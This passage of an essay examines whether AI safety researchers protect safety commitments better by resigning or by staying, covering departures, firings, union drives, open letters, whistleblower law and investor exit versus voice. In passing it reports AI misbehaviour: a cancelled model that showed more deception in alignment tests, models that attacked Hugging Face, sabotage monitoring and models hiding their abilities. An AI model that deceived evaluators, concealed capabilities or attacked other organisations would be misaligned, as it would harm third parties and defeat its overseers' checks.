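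The two accounts mostly agree about who does the work. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as cyberattacks and biology. OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now had an overall view.

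OpenAI therefore did not stop the work, and resignations did not end the team. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had come from Anthropic and stayed at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). The remaining worry is about voice, because the head of one team can object to a release over its combined risks, whereas three specialists may each find the risks in their own area acceptable.

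OpenAI's safety leadership has changed often. Lilian Weng, its head of safety systems, left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. Her replacement, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026, and OpenAI gave Mia Glaese responsibility for research and safety, WIRED reported. By August the company described Jain as head of safety. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, and Chloe Bakalar, who led work on ethics, had also recently left. Senior people in sales and operations left in the same period, so some of this turnover may be ordinary for a fast-growing company.

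David Robinson's resignation came closer to removing a defender of a safety commitment. He had helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He thought OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then finding and fixing their problems had become too dangerous as models grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear power plant operators do, and he expected the pressure to do so to come from outside. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

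On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed badly in alignment tests and shown more deception. Safety staff were leaving, but the people and procedures that remained could still stop a product. We can't judge from one cancelled release how well they would do next time, and Robinson's criticism was that OpenAI relied too heavily on catching problems late.

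In the same week, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including by giving material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Because these were dismissals, they are weak evidence of whether resigning works, but they did remove people who had been using voice. All three had posted about AI risks after Coxon left, and Korbak had written that he disliked much of what OpenAI did but was glad that he could say so, according to Axadle's *OpenAI Fires Three Staffers Over Mishandling of Sensitive Information*. There is no public evidence that OpenAI fired them for those posts, but their colleagues may still become more careful about speaking up.

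### Military contracts at Google DeepMind

Several researchers left Google DeepMind in 2026 because Google had agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, had spent months asking for stronger restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He said senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign the agreement. He resigned in June, after Google signed it.

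Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori then resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight wasn't good enough for military and classified work. Liguori objected that the technology made it easier to increase the brutality of war, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Biddle (2026) stressed in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori was reacting to current contracts, not speculation about an AI apocalypse. Google has said its agreements set conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

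Turner tried voice first and left when it failed, which is the order Hirschman would have recommended. About 600 employees had also signed a petition in April. Neither the petition nor the resignations stopped the deal, and Google could probably replace three researchers more easily than it could withdraw from a government contract.

### Where do people go when they leave?

Few of these researchers went to a stricter developer. Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Coxon did the same in 2026. SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. They may have wanted a more careful employer, but Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were gaining value. Scandinaro's move to OpenAI shows that safety specialists go in both directions.

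Other researchers who left started companies or non-profits. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will not release a product until it has built a safe superintelligence, and Weng helped start Thinking Machines Lab. Kokotajlo set up a non-profit to forecast AI progress, and Brundage set up one to promote independent audits of AI companies.

The people who left Anthropic in protest or doubt have mostly moved further from AI development. Sharma talked of pursuing poetry, and Coxon plans to work for a non-profit. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit in the summer of 2026 and spent the next three months talking to people at other developers, safety groups and news organisations. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that few people leave the company.

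Hirschman's theory predicts this pattern if Anthropic is the most careful developer. Staff may equally have stayed because the company was about to go public and their shares were worth a great deal.

### Is any other developer stricter?

Anthropic ranks first by a small margin in published ratings, but no developer gets a good mark. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, grades companies on criteria that include their published policies, testing and plans for controlling very powerful AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well each company's written policies manage risk.

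| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Commitments loosened | Commitments tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | May 2025: narrowed its promise to protect models from theft by insiders. February 2026: replaced its pledge to pause with conditional ones | February 2026: regular Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | April 2025: stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | April 2025: named new risks to study, such as models that hide their abilities |
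| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | February 2025: its parent company dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which was separate from the safety framework | September 2025: added harmful manipulation, and did more on models that resist human control |

Meta and xAI both got a D from the Future of Life Institute, and SaferAI gave them 22% and 18%, respectively. All these scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 change, so they can't show whether Anthropic is still ahead. They also measure what companies publish, which may differ from what the companies do.

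The table shows no obvious alternative for a researcher who joined Anthropic because of its old promise to pause. OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do. But a researcher who fears that AI will manipulate people might prefer Google DeepMind, which added that risk five months after OpenAI dropped a similar one.

The changes also resemble the case in which rivals get worse together, because a researcher who leaves one company will find a similar clause at the next. But the companies have tightened other parts of their frameworks in the same period, so the overall change in their safety policies is mixed.

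### What leaving has achieved

Researchers who resign can describe a developer's problems to people who can act on them, whereas employees warn managers, who may already know. Coxon, whose warning reached a senator, now argues that only political action will slow the companies down. Leaving may also help people recognize their own biases. Zarkesh wrote that he hadn't realized how motivated his reasoning was until he left Anthropic, where intelligent and well-meaning colleagues shared his biases.

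His letter is unusual because it directly criticises the loss of the pledge to pause, which he lists among the safety policies that gave way to competition. But he left about six months after that change, and only "in part" because he had stopped believing that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He also credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying a training run and moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety work.

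Public warnings can be self-serving. Landymore complains that some resignations advertise the person leaving or a new company. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. A warning can be true even if its author wants attention, but it's easier to trust when the author gives up something to make it, as Coxon did with his Anthropic shares.

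Former staff have also built organisations that now check developers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in early 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation project became METR. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR staff worked in OpenAI's offices for six days and published a report. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable, and agreed that the access fell short of what Altman had promised in September. Those researchers might have found it harder to criticise the terms in public if they had still been employees.

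There is less evidence that resignations make it harder for a developer to recruit. Amodei says that candidates respond to responsible practices and that competitors notice. But OpenAI filled most of the senior safety posts it wanted to fill, one of them with someone from Anthropic. To show an effect, we would need to know how many people turned down a job or never applied.

New rivals are the most visible result of exit and the hardest to judge. Anthropic's founders gained far more influence over how companies write safety policies than they seem to have had as OpenAI employees, but they also created another competitor. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic significantly sped up the AI race, partly by pressuring OpenAI and Google. If he's right, the 2020–21 departures helped produce both the safety frameworks and the competitive pressure that later weakened them.

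### What leaving may have cost

The clearest harm from resignations is that fewer people who will object remain inside the company. At OpenAI in 2024, each departure made staying less attractive. The loss of two leaders ended a team, their replacement left within three months, and Campbell found the company worse once her colleagues had gone.

A company also loses knowledge of why it made a promise. Someone who helped write a safety framework knows which sentences caused arguments and which dangers they were meant to prevent, while a replacement has only the text. When a manager proposes cutting a sentence that looks redundant, the person who could explain it may be working elsewhere, and confidentiality may stop her from explaining it in public.

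Researchers who resign often leave one at a time, which puts less pressure on the company than acting together would. Kokotajlo thought the people who left OpenAI's AGI safety work had given up individually rather than coordinated. If fourteen of them had announced together that they would resign unless OpenAI delivered the promised computing power, they might have got an answer. Instead, they left over several months, which gave managers time to adjust to each departure.

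The argument that resignations weakened commitments assumes, however, that the leavers would have succeeded if they had stayed. Superalignment didn't get its computing power while Leike and Sutskever were in charge, and Turner spent months arguing against a contract that Google signed anyway. Employees protect very little by staying if managers ignore them. Most of the exits from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also involved too few people to change the balance of opinion in organisations of that size. OpenAI's small AGI safety group is the only place where enough people left to make a serious difference.

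### What evidence would settle the question?

Developers could supply most of the missing evidence. They know how many people worked on safety each month, who resigned, what reasons they gave privately and who replaced them. Outsiders hear mainly from people who want publicity. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, told colleagues in an internal message that the company had turned his team into a propaganda arm, then left quietly, so a count of public resignations might easily have missed him.

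| What to measure | If departures protect commitments | If departures remove defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Objections when managers next propose a weaker commitment | At least as many as before | Fewer, mostly because the earlier objectors have gone |
| Views of new staff | Similar to those of the people they replaced | Less concerned about the commitment |
| Candidates who turn down jobs | More of them mention the weakened commitment | No change |
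| The text of the safety framework | Stricter after many departures than at similar firms with few | Looser after many departures than at similar firms with few |

Comparing these numbers before and after a wave of resignations wouldn't show whether the resignations caused any change. A company whose managers care little about safety may both lose safety researchers and weaken its commitments, even if the departures have no effect. The study of Swedish emigration dealt with a similar problem by using frost, which drove people to leave for reasons unrelated to local politics.

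Vesting dates could serve the same purpose at an AI developer. Suppose a company weakens a commitment in June. Twenty of the 50 members of one team received a large block of shares in May, while 20 members of a similar team will receive theirs in December. The first 20 would lose much less money by leaving in June, and this difference depends on hiring dates, which probably have little to do with views on safety. If more of the first team resign, and that team then objects less when managers propose another change, the departures probably removed defenders. If managers become more careful with teams whose members would lose little money by leaving, exit is protecting the commitment.

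This would work only with many teams and several policy changes, and the researchers would need confidential pay records. Four outside assessors are now studying OpenAI's models and safeguards at the company, but their access to staff comes with limits. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

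## What power do employees have if they stay?

Employees have the most power when they threaten to leave together and the company can't replace them. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees used that threat to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed. Petitions have a mixed record. One at Google helped end a military contract in 2018, but another failed to stop a new agreement in 2026. Employees can also report wrongdoing to managers or regulators, and some laws protect them if they do. But if a developer follows the proper procedure to weaken its own safety policy, employees usually have no wrongdoing to report.

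### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and neither staff nor investors had a vote. OpenAI told investors that its mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity came before any duty to make a profit. Formally, outsiders had a form of constitutional voice, because the board was supposed to act for them.

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

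Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. It offered OpenAI's staff jobs there at the same pay.

On Monday, employees sent the board a letter warning that they might all move to Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The directors gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman returned under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

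The staff's threat to leave was credible, and OpenAI was worth little without them. No court or regulator overruled the directors, who kept their legal power until they agreed to give it up. But they couldn't use it without losing nearly all the staff.

The signatories wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI and had failed to support their accusations with evidence, despite repeated requests. They also wrote that the board had told senior managers that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with the company's mission. An employee who cared about safety could have signed in good faith, since a collapse would have moved most of OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, which had no comparable duty to humanity. Shear had also said the board didn't remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

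They also had a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some employees stood to lose millions of dollars. Business Insider later reported that many employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, so the threat may have been partly a bluff.

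In 2024, Toner, one of Altman's critics, said he had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said staff had heard that they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. She and McCauley concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

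The directors weakened their own position by not publishing their examples on the Friday. If they had, some staff might have sided with them and others might have waited. The staff's victory is also weak evidence of whether they would do the same for a safety commitment. They could move to Microsoft with the same pay, boss and colleagues, but people who walked out over a pledge to pause might find no rival willing to hire all of them and make that pledge.

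### Project Maven and the contracts that followed

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

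Employees tried again in 2026 with a petition against Google's classified military work, but it failed. Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows any lawful government purpose, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. It reportedly bars domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", but Google can't veto the government's decisions, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

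Several things had changed since 2018. About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the staff, signed the Maven letter, while well under 1% signed the 2026 petition, when the company was more than twice as large. Google had told staff that the Maven contract was worth only about $9 million, although its executives hoped for much more later. Refusing had also become riskier. Truthout reports that the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, after the company refused to lift its restrictions on military use. Several of Google's rivals had signed similar agreements, so a researcher who objected had fewer places to go.

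Even the success of 2018 was limited, because employees won a change of policy but no say over later changes. The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors, and its forces have reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google joined a large cloud computing contract for the US military in 2022, and in 2025 it dropped its promise on weapons.

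### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. The letter said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It added that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together.

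The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Some were technical, such as ways to check what other developers are doing, and others were institutional. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development if it became necessary, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported. Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* overstated the request by reporting that they wanted the government to slow development.

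The narrow wording let people with different views sign. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

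Many signatories ran the companies the letter was about. They included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic supported the letter and OpenAI agreed with its aim, while Meta declined to comment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers are rough, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Still, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees had signed the letter to its board in 2023. That letter made an urgent demand when the employees' own shares were at stake, whereas the newer one asked for research into a future option.

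The letter was a use of voice, but mostly not against the signatories' employers. Nobody threatened to resign, and a company could endorse it without changing anything. It may have helped staff mainly by showing them how many colleagues shared their worries. An engineer who raises the subject at work is also in a safer position if her chief executive has also signed the letter.

From August to December, AI leaders publicly agreed on a lot, but little of it became law. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to let the government block dangerous training runs and releases, and Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact requiring that humans always control AI. But Ya Libnan's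 *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace. By then, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a law had become more likely because Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections.

Some employees were asking for more in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. It reports that many staff no longer believed anyone could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several thought executives were out of touch with the danger. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic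 said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a delay in training.

We can't tell how much employees contributed to that delay, because outsiders see only the decision. Managers may already have agreed with them. But private objections from staff the company depends on could easily have mattered more than the signatures.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A union can bring employees' separate complaints together in a permanent organisation with a legal right to negotiate. Google DeepMind's staff in London are trying to form the first union at a leading AI developer. Computer Weekly reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there voted for the plan in April 2026, although the figure doesn't measure support among non-members. In May, they asked Google to recognise both the Communication Workers Union and Unite, another union.

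The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries and to restore its promise on weapons. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. If met, these last two demands would let staff do more than complain, because a manager could not simply order them to build a system they objected to.

Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles disputes over union recognition in Great Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google DeepMind said it had listened to both sides and acted in good faith. By 1 December, the organisers expected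 a vote soon among about 1,200 employees.

Winning the vote wouldn't settle what employees can negotiate about. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind argues staff may bargain over holidays and hours but not over which contracts the company accepts. The company has a point, because when the law forces a British employer to recognise a union, the default subjects for bargaining are pay, hours and holidays. The union would have to persuade or pressure Google to discuss anything else.

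Some Google staff have talked about "research strikes", in which they would refuse work that significantly improves products such as Gemini, the company's AI model. British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as their own working conditions or duties. A demand for the right to refuse particular projects fits that description better than a demand that Google cancel a contract.

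The staff have bargaining power. Google DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn writes that its human resources team worries a great deal about losing them. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that this power won't last, because AI researchers are building systems that could do their own jobs. In terms of the game between a citizen and a government, automation would reduce *L*, the value of the researchers' loyalty. Staff who want a lasting say over safety commitments would therefore do better to win formal rights now, while they are still hard to replace.

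In one respect, exit has already helped the people who stayed. Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October, disclosed that researchers' contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. Google then told staff that it wouldn't enforce the clause against former employees and removed that part from new contracts, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Current staff want it removed from their contracts too, so they don't have to rely on Google's assurance.

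Since 30 October, British law has given unions a right to contact workers at their workplaces. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* reports that another union, Prospect, has agreed terms of access with Google UK. The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but not those at DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Access only lets a union recruit, so it doesn't yet give employees a say in safety policy.

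### Reporting a breach

An employee who can't organise her colleagues may still be able to report a problem. Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible noncompliance. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to send complaints about the officer to the board. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI let any employee raise concerns about violations and promised to investigate.

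Procedures like these compare what the company does with what its policy currently requires. Suppose the policy says that a model must pass a certain test before release. An employee can report a manager who skips the test. But if the board removes that requirement first, releasing the model without the test isn't a breach, and there's nothing to report unless the board ignored its own rules for changing the policy.

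Outside reviewers can make it easier for employees to speak up. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they hadn't shared with senior managers, though some may censor themselves. But a compliance review assesses whether a company follows its current policy, and a separate adequacy review would assess whether that policy is good enough.

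California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a protected way to report concerns outside the company. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn what developers are doing. The law bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report to a manager with authority over them, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

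SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on a pretraining team might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who take their concerns to a newspaper.

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary promise in the framework is therefore binding until the company removes or weakens it, which it may do if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both when it replaced its pledge to pause in February 2026, so an employee who objected would have had little to report.

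Even a breach of an unchanged policy can be hard to prove. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause. Such wording makes it hard for an employee to show that her company broke a commitment. Stelling and colleagues add that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

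The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, covering employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Anyone covered can report a breach to their company or a regulator, and can go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time or the danger is imminent. It's less certain that a researcher employed in San Francisco could rely on these rules.

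The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. If a developer weakened its safety policy so much that the policy no longer met this requirement, an employee could report the policy itself. But she couldn't object to a weaker policy that still met the requirement, even if it broke a promise that had attracted her to the job.

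US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Does lawfully weakening a policy count? |
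|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own procedure | Usually all staff | Breaches of the current policy | No, unless the company skipped its own procedure for changes |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the law, including of the company's own framework | No, if the company publishes the change and its reasons, though staff could report a resulting danger |
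| EU whistleblower rules | Staff, contractors, applicants, former staff and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | Only if the new policy falls below the Act's requirements |
| Proposed US federal act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to serious danger | Not by itself |

Two of these channels do cover dangers that break no rule. An employee could argue that a weaker policy has led her company to run a specific and serious risk. She would need evidence about a particular model or plan, which is harder to provide when the catastrophe is more speculative.

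### Why people report wrongdoing

People usually need a strong reason to report their employer, because doing so often leaves them much worse off. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for that reason in 30 cases from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from a US non-profit and the other from Wikipedia. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, recording facts about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened next.

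At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, but many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge, and about a quarter had something to gain financially. Because whistleblowers have an incentive to sound noble, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered why colleagues in the same position had kept quiet.

Most of the whistleblowers spoke up while they still worked for the organisation. Half began by reporting the problem internally, but at least 83% had gone outside the organisation by their final report. This pattern is close to what Hirschman would expect from loyal members, and it suggests that internal channels often failed them.

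Between 57% and 67% of them faced retaliation, such as harassment or dismissal. This is a range because the sources left some cases unclear. The careers of about half suffered. Before they spoke up, at least 43% had worried about retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

We can't use the sample to estimate how often people stay silent, because everyone in it spoke and got some result. It also leans towards famous cases, which probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity. It has only thirty cases, none involving an AI developer. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing, so many of these people could point to a rule their employer had broken, which an AI researcher who objects to a weaker policy often can't do.

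Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would protect them, let them report anonymously and pay them a share of any penalty. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties. At those rates, an employee whose report led to the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation would earn between $100,000 and $300,000, which may be far less than her unvested shares are worth. She would earn nothing for reporting a lawful change of policy, because it leads to no penalty.

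### Is it better to stay?

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a case for staying. He imagined a developer that is rushing to keep up with its rivals and mostly doesn't worry that its AI might act against people's wishes. About ten of its employees do worry. They can't make the company slow down, but they have some computing power and enough goodwill to introduce safety measures that need few resources and don't disrupt anyone's work.

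Ten employees who stay might accomplish a lot. They could set up a program that watches for signs that a model is sabotaging its work, and collect evidence of bad behaviour that persuades colleagues or outsiders. If they resigned, perhaps nobody else would do this work. They could do it without winning arguments with the board, so they would be useful even at a company that ignores its staff's opinions.

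This is a good argument for doing safety work inside a careless company, but it applies less to defending a commitment. Managers tolerate the ten employees because the company gives up little by adopting their measures. Keeping a promise to pause means giving up a lot whenever the promise matters, so ten people with little influence would not persuade managers to keep it.

Critics of staying also worry about how it affects the people who do it. Hirschman described the government's accepted doubters during the Vietnam War, drawing on James Thomson, who had worked in the State Department and the White House. Thomson recalled that President Johnson used to greet one of these doubters, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

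Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which an official keeps quiet about one decision so that he'll have influence over a more important one later, then reasons the same way when that one arrives. A safety researcher could do this for years. She might let a weaker pledge pass in February to protect her influence over a release in June, then accept the release because a bigger model is due in the autumn. Her unvested shares would make each of these decisions easier to justify.

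Staying can also lend the company legitimacy. Liguori worked on running electricity grids more efficiently at Google DeepMind, but she said she couldn't in good faith help send the message that the company built AI to benefit humanity, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in HR NEWS. By the same reasoning, a respected safety team can reassure recruits and politicians even when managers overrule it. But some of that reassurance is deserved if the team's safeguards work.

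After a departing colleague put her in touch with the union organisers, Liguori stayed for another year to help them and to arrange a protest outside the office. She resigned after deciding that petitions weren't enough, and later said that the staff should have gone on strike.

Someone who stays can guard against the effectiveness trap by deciding in advance what would make her leave. She might resolve to go if the company releases a model that failed the company's safety tests, or if she can't name one decision she changed in the past year. But she can revise a private resolution as easily as a company can revise its safety policy, so telling a few colleagues about it would help.

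## Which way do investors and customers push when they can leave?

Investors and customers push a developer towards what they want from it, which only sometimes includes safety. In 2024 and 2025, investors promised OpenAI money on condition that it change a structure that limited their profits. In 2026, some customers left ChatGPT because they wanted tighter limits on military use, while the Pentagon cut off Anthropic because it wanted looser ones. Economic theory suggests that small shareholders who care a little about strangers can protect them better by voting than by selling. But small shareholders can't outvote the founders at Anthropic, and the public can't yet buy shares in OpenAI.

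### Selling compared with voting

The Wall Street rule of selling instead of arguing makes sense for a small shareholder who only wants to protect her savings, because one small shareholder rarely changes a company by complaining, but it makes less sense if she wants the company to behave better.

Suppose an AI developer has one million shareholders with equal stakes. A safer policy would cost the company $100 million, or $100 per shareholder, and prevent $500 million of harm to other people. One shareholder weighs harm to strangers at only a millionth of its value. The $500 million counts as $500 to her, which is more than the $100 she would lose, so she votes for the safer policy. If most of the others feel the same way, the policy passes and every shareholder pays, including those who voted against it.

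If she sells her shares instead, the buyer pays her, not the company, so the company loses no money. It may keep its old policy, and if the buyer cares less about strangers than she did, the safer policy also loses a vote.

### What the theory assumes

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models this choice using firms that pollute. Each firm can pay a fixed cost, *d*, to become clean, which prevents harm, *h*, to people worldwide. Society gains from the clean-up if *h* is greater than *d*. Every investor owns a tiny part of every firm and gives other people's welfare a weight, *λ*, between 0 and 1. An investor with a *λ* of 0 is purely selfish, while one with a *λ* of 0.1 would give up $1 if it saved other people more than $10.

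The economists first suppose that shareholders hold a binding vote on whether a firm should become clean, and that each votes as if hers were the deciding vote. Each also considers what the clean-up would cost the other shareholders. In the example of the AI developer, subtracting that cost reduces the benefit to others from $500 million to about $400 million. The shareholder values the remaining benefit at $400, which is still more than her own $100 cost. She would vote for the policy even if she cared about strangers only a third as much.

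When a firm has enough shareholders, each one's own loss is close to zero, so voting gives the best result for society as long as most investors care about others even slightly. Broccardo and colleagues compare this to a tax because the minority has to pay too.

Their real example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could either burn its waste or keep releasing a toxic substance called PFOA into the Ohio River. Burning the waste would have cost $19 million and prevented an estimated $350 million of harm, but DuPont kept releasing PFOA. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of the company, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have favored it only if their *λ* was above about 0.01. Someone with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have lost 19 cents. The economists stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.

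Economists usually think well of large shareholders because such shareholders have enough at stake to monitor managers. In this model, however, they can be worse than small shareholders for everybody else, since they bear more of the cost when the company behaves well.

### Why selling does less

Investors who sell put pressure on a firm through its share price. If some investors announce that they will own only clean firms, demand for shares in dirty firms falls. Managers who want a higher price may then cut pollution. But the lower price also attracts investors who don't mind pollution, and their purchases push the price partway back up.

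Let *s* be the share of investors who divest, meaning that they refuse to hold dirty firms. The share of firms that become clean is then *s* − *ks*(1 − *s*). The number *k* is higher when cleaning up is expensive or when other investors readily buy what the divestors sell. With a *k* of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Investors who divest | Firms that become clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% |
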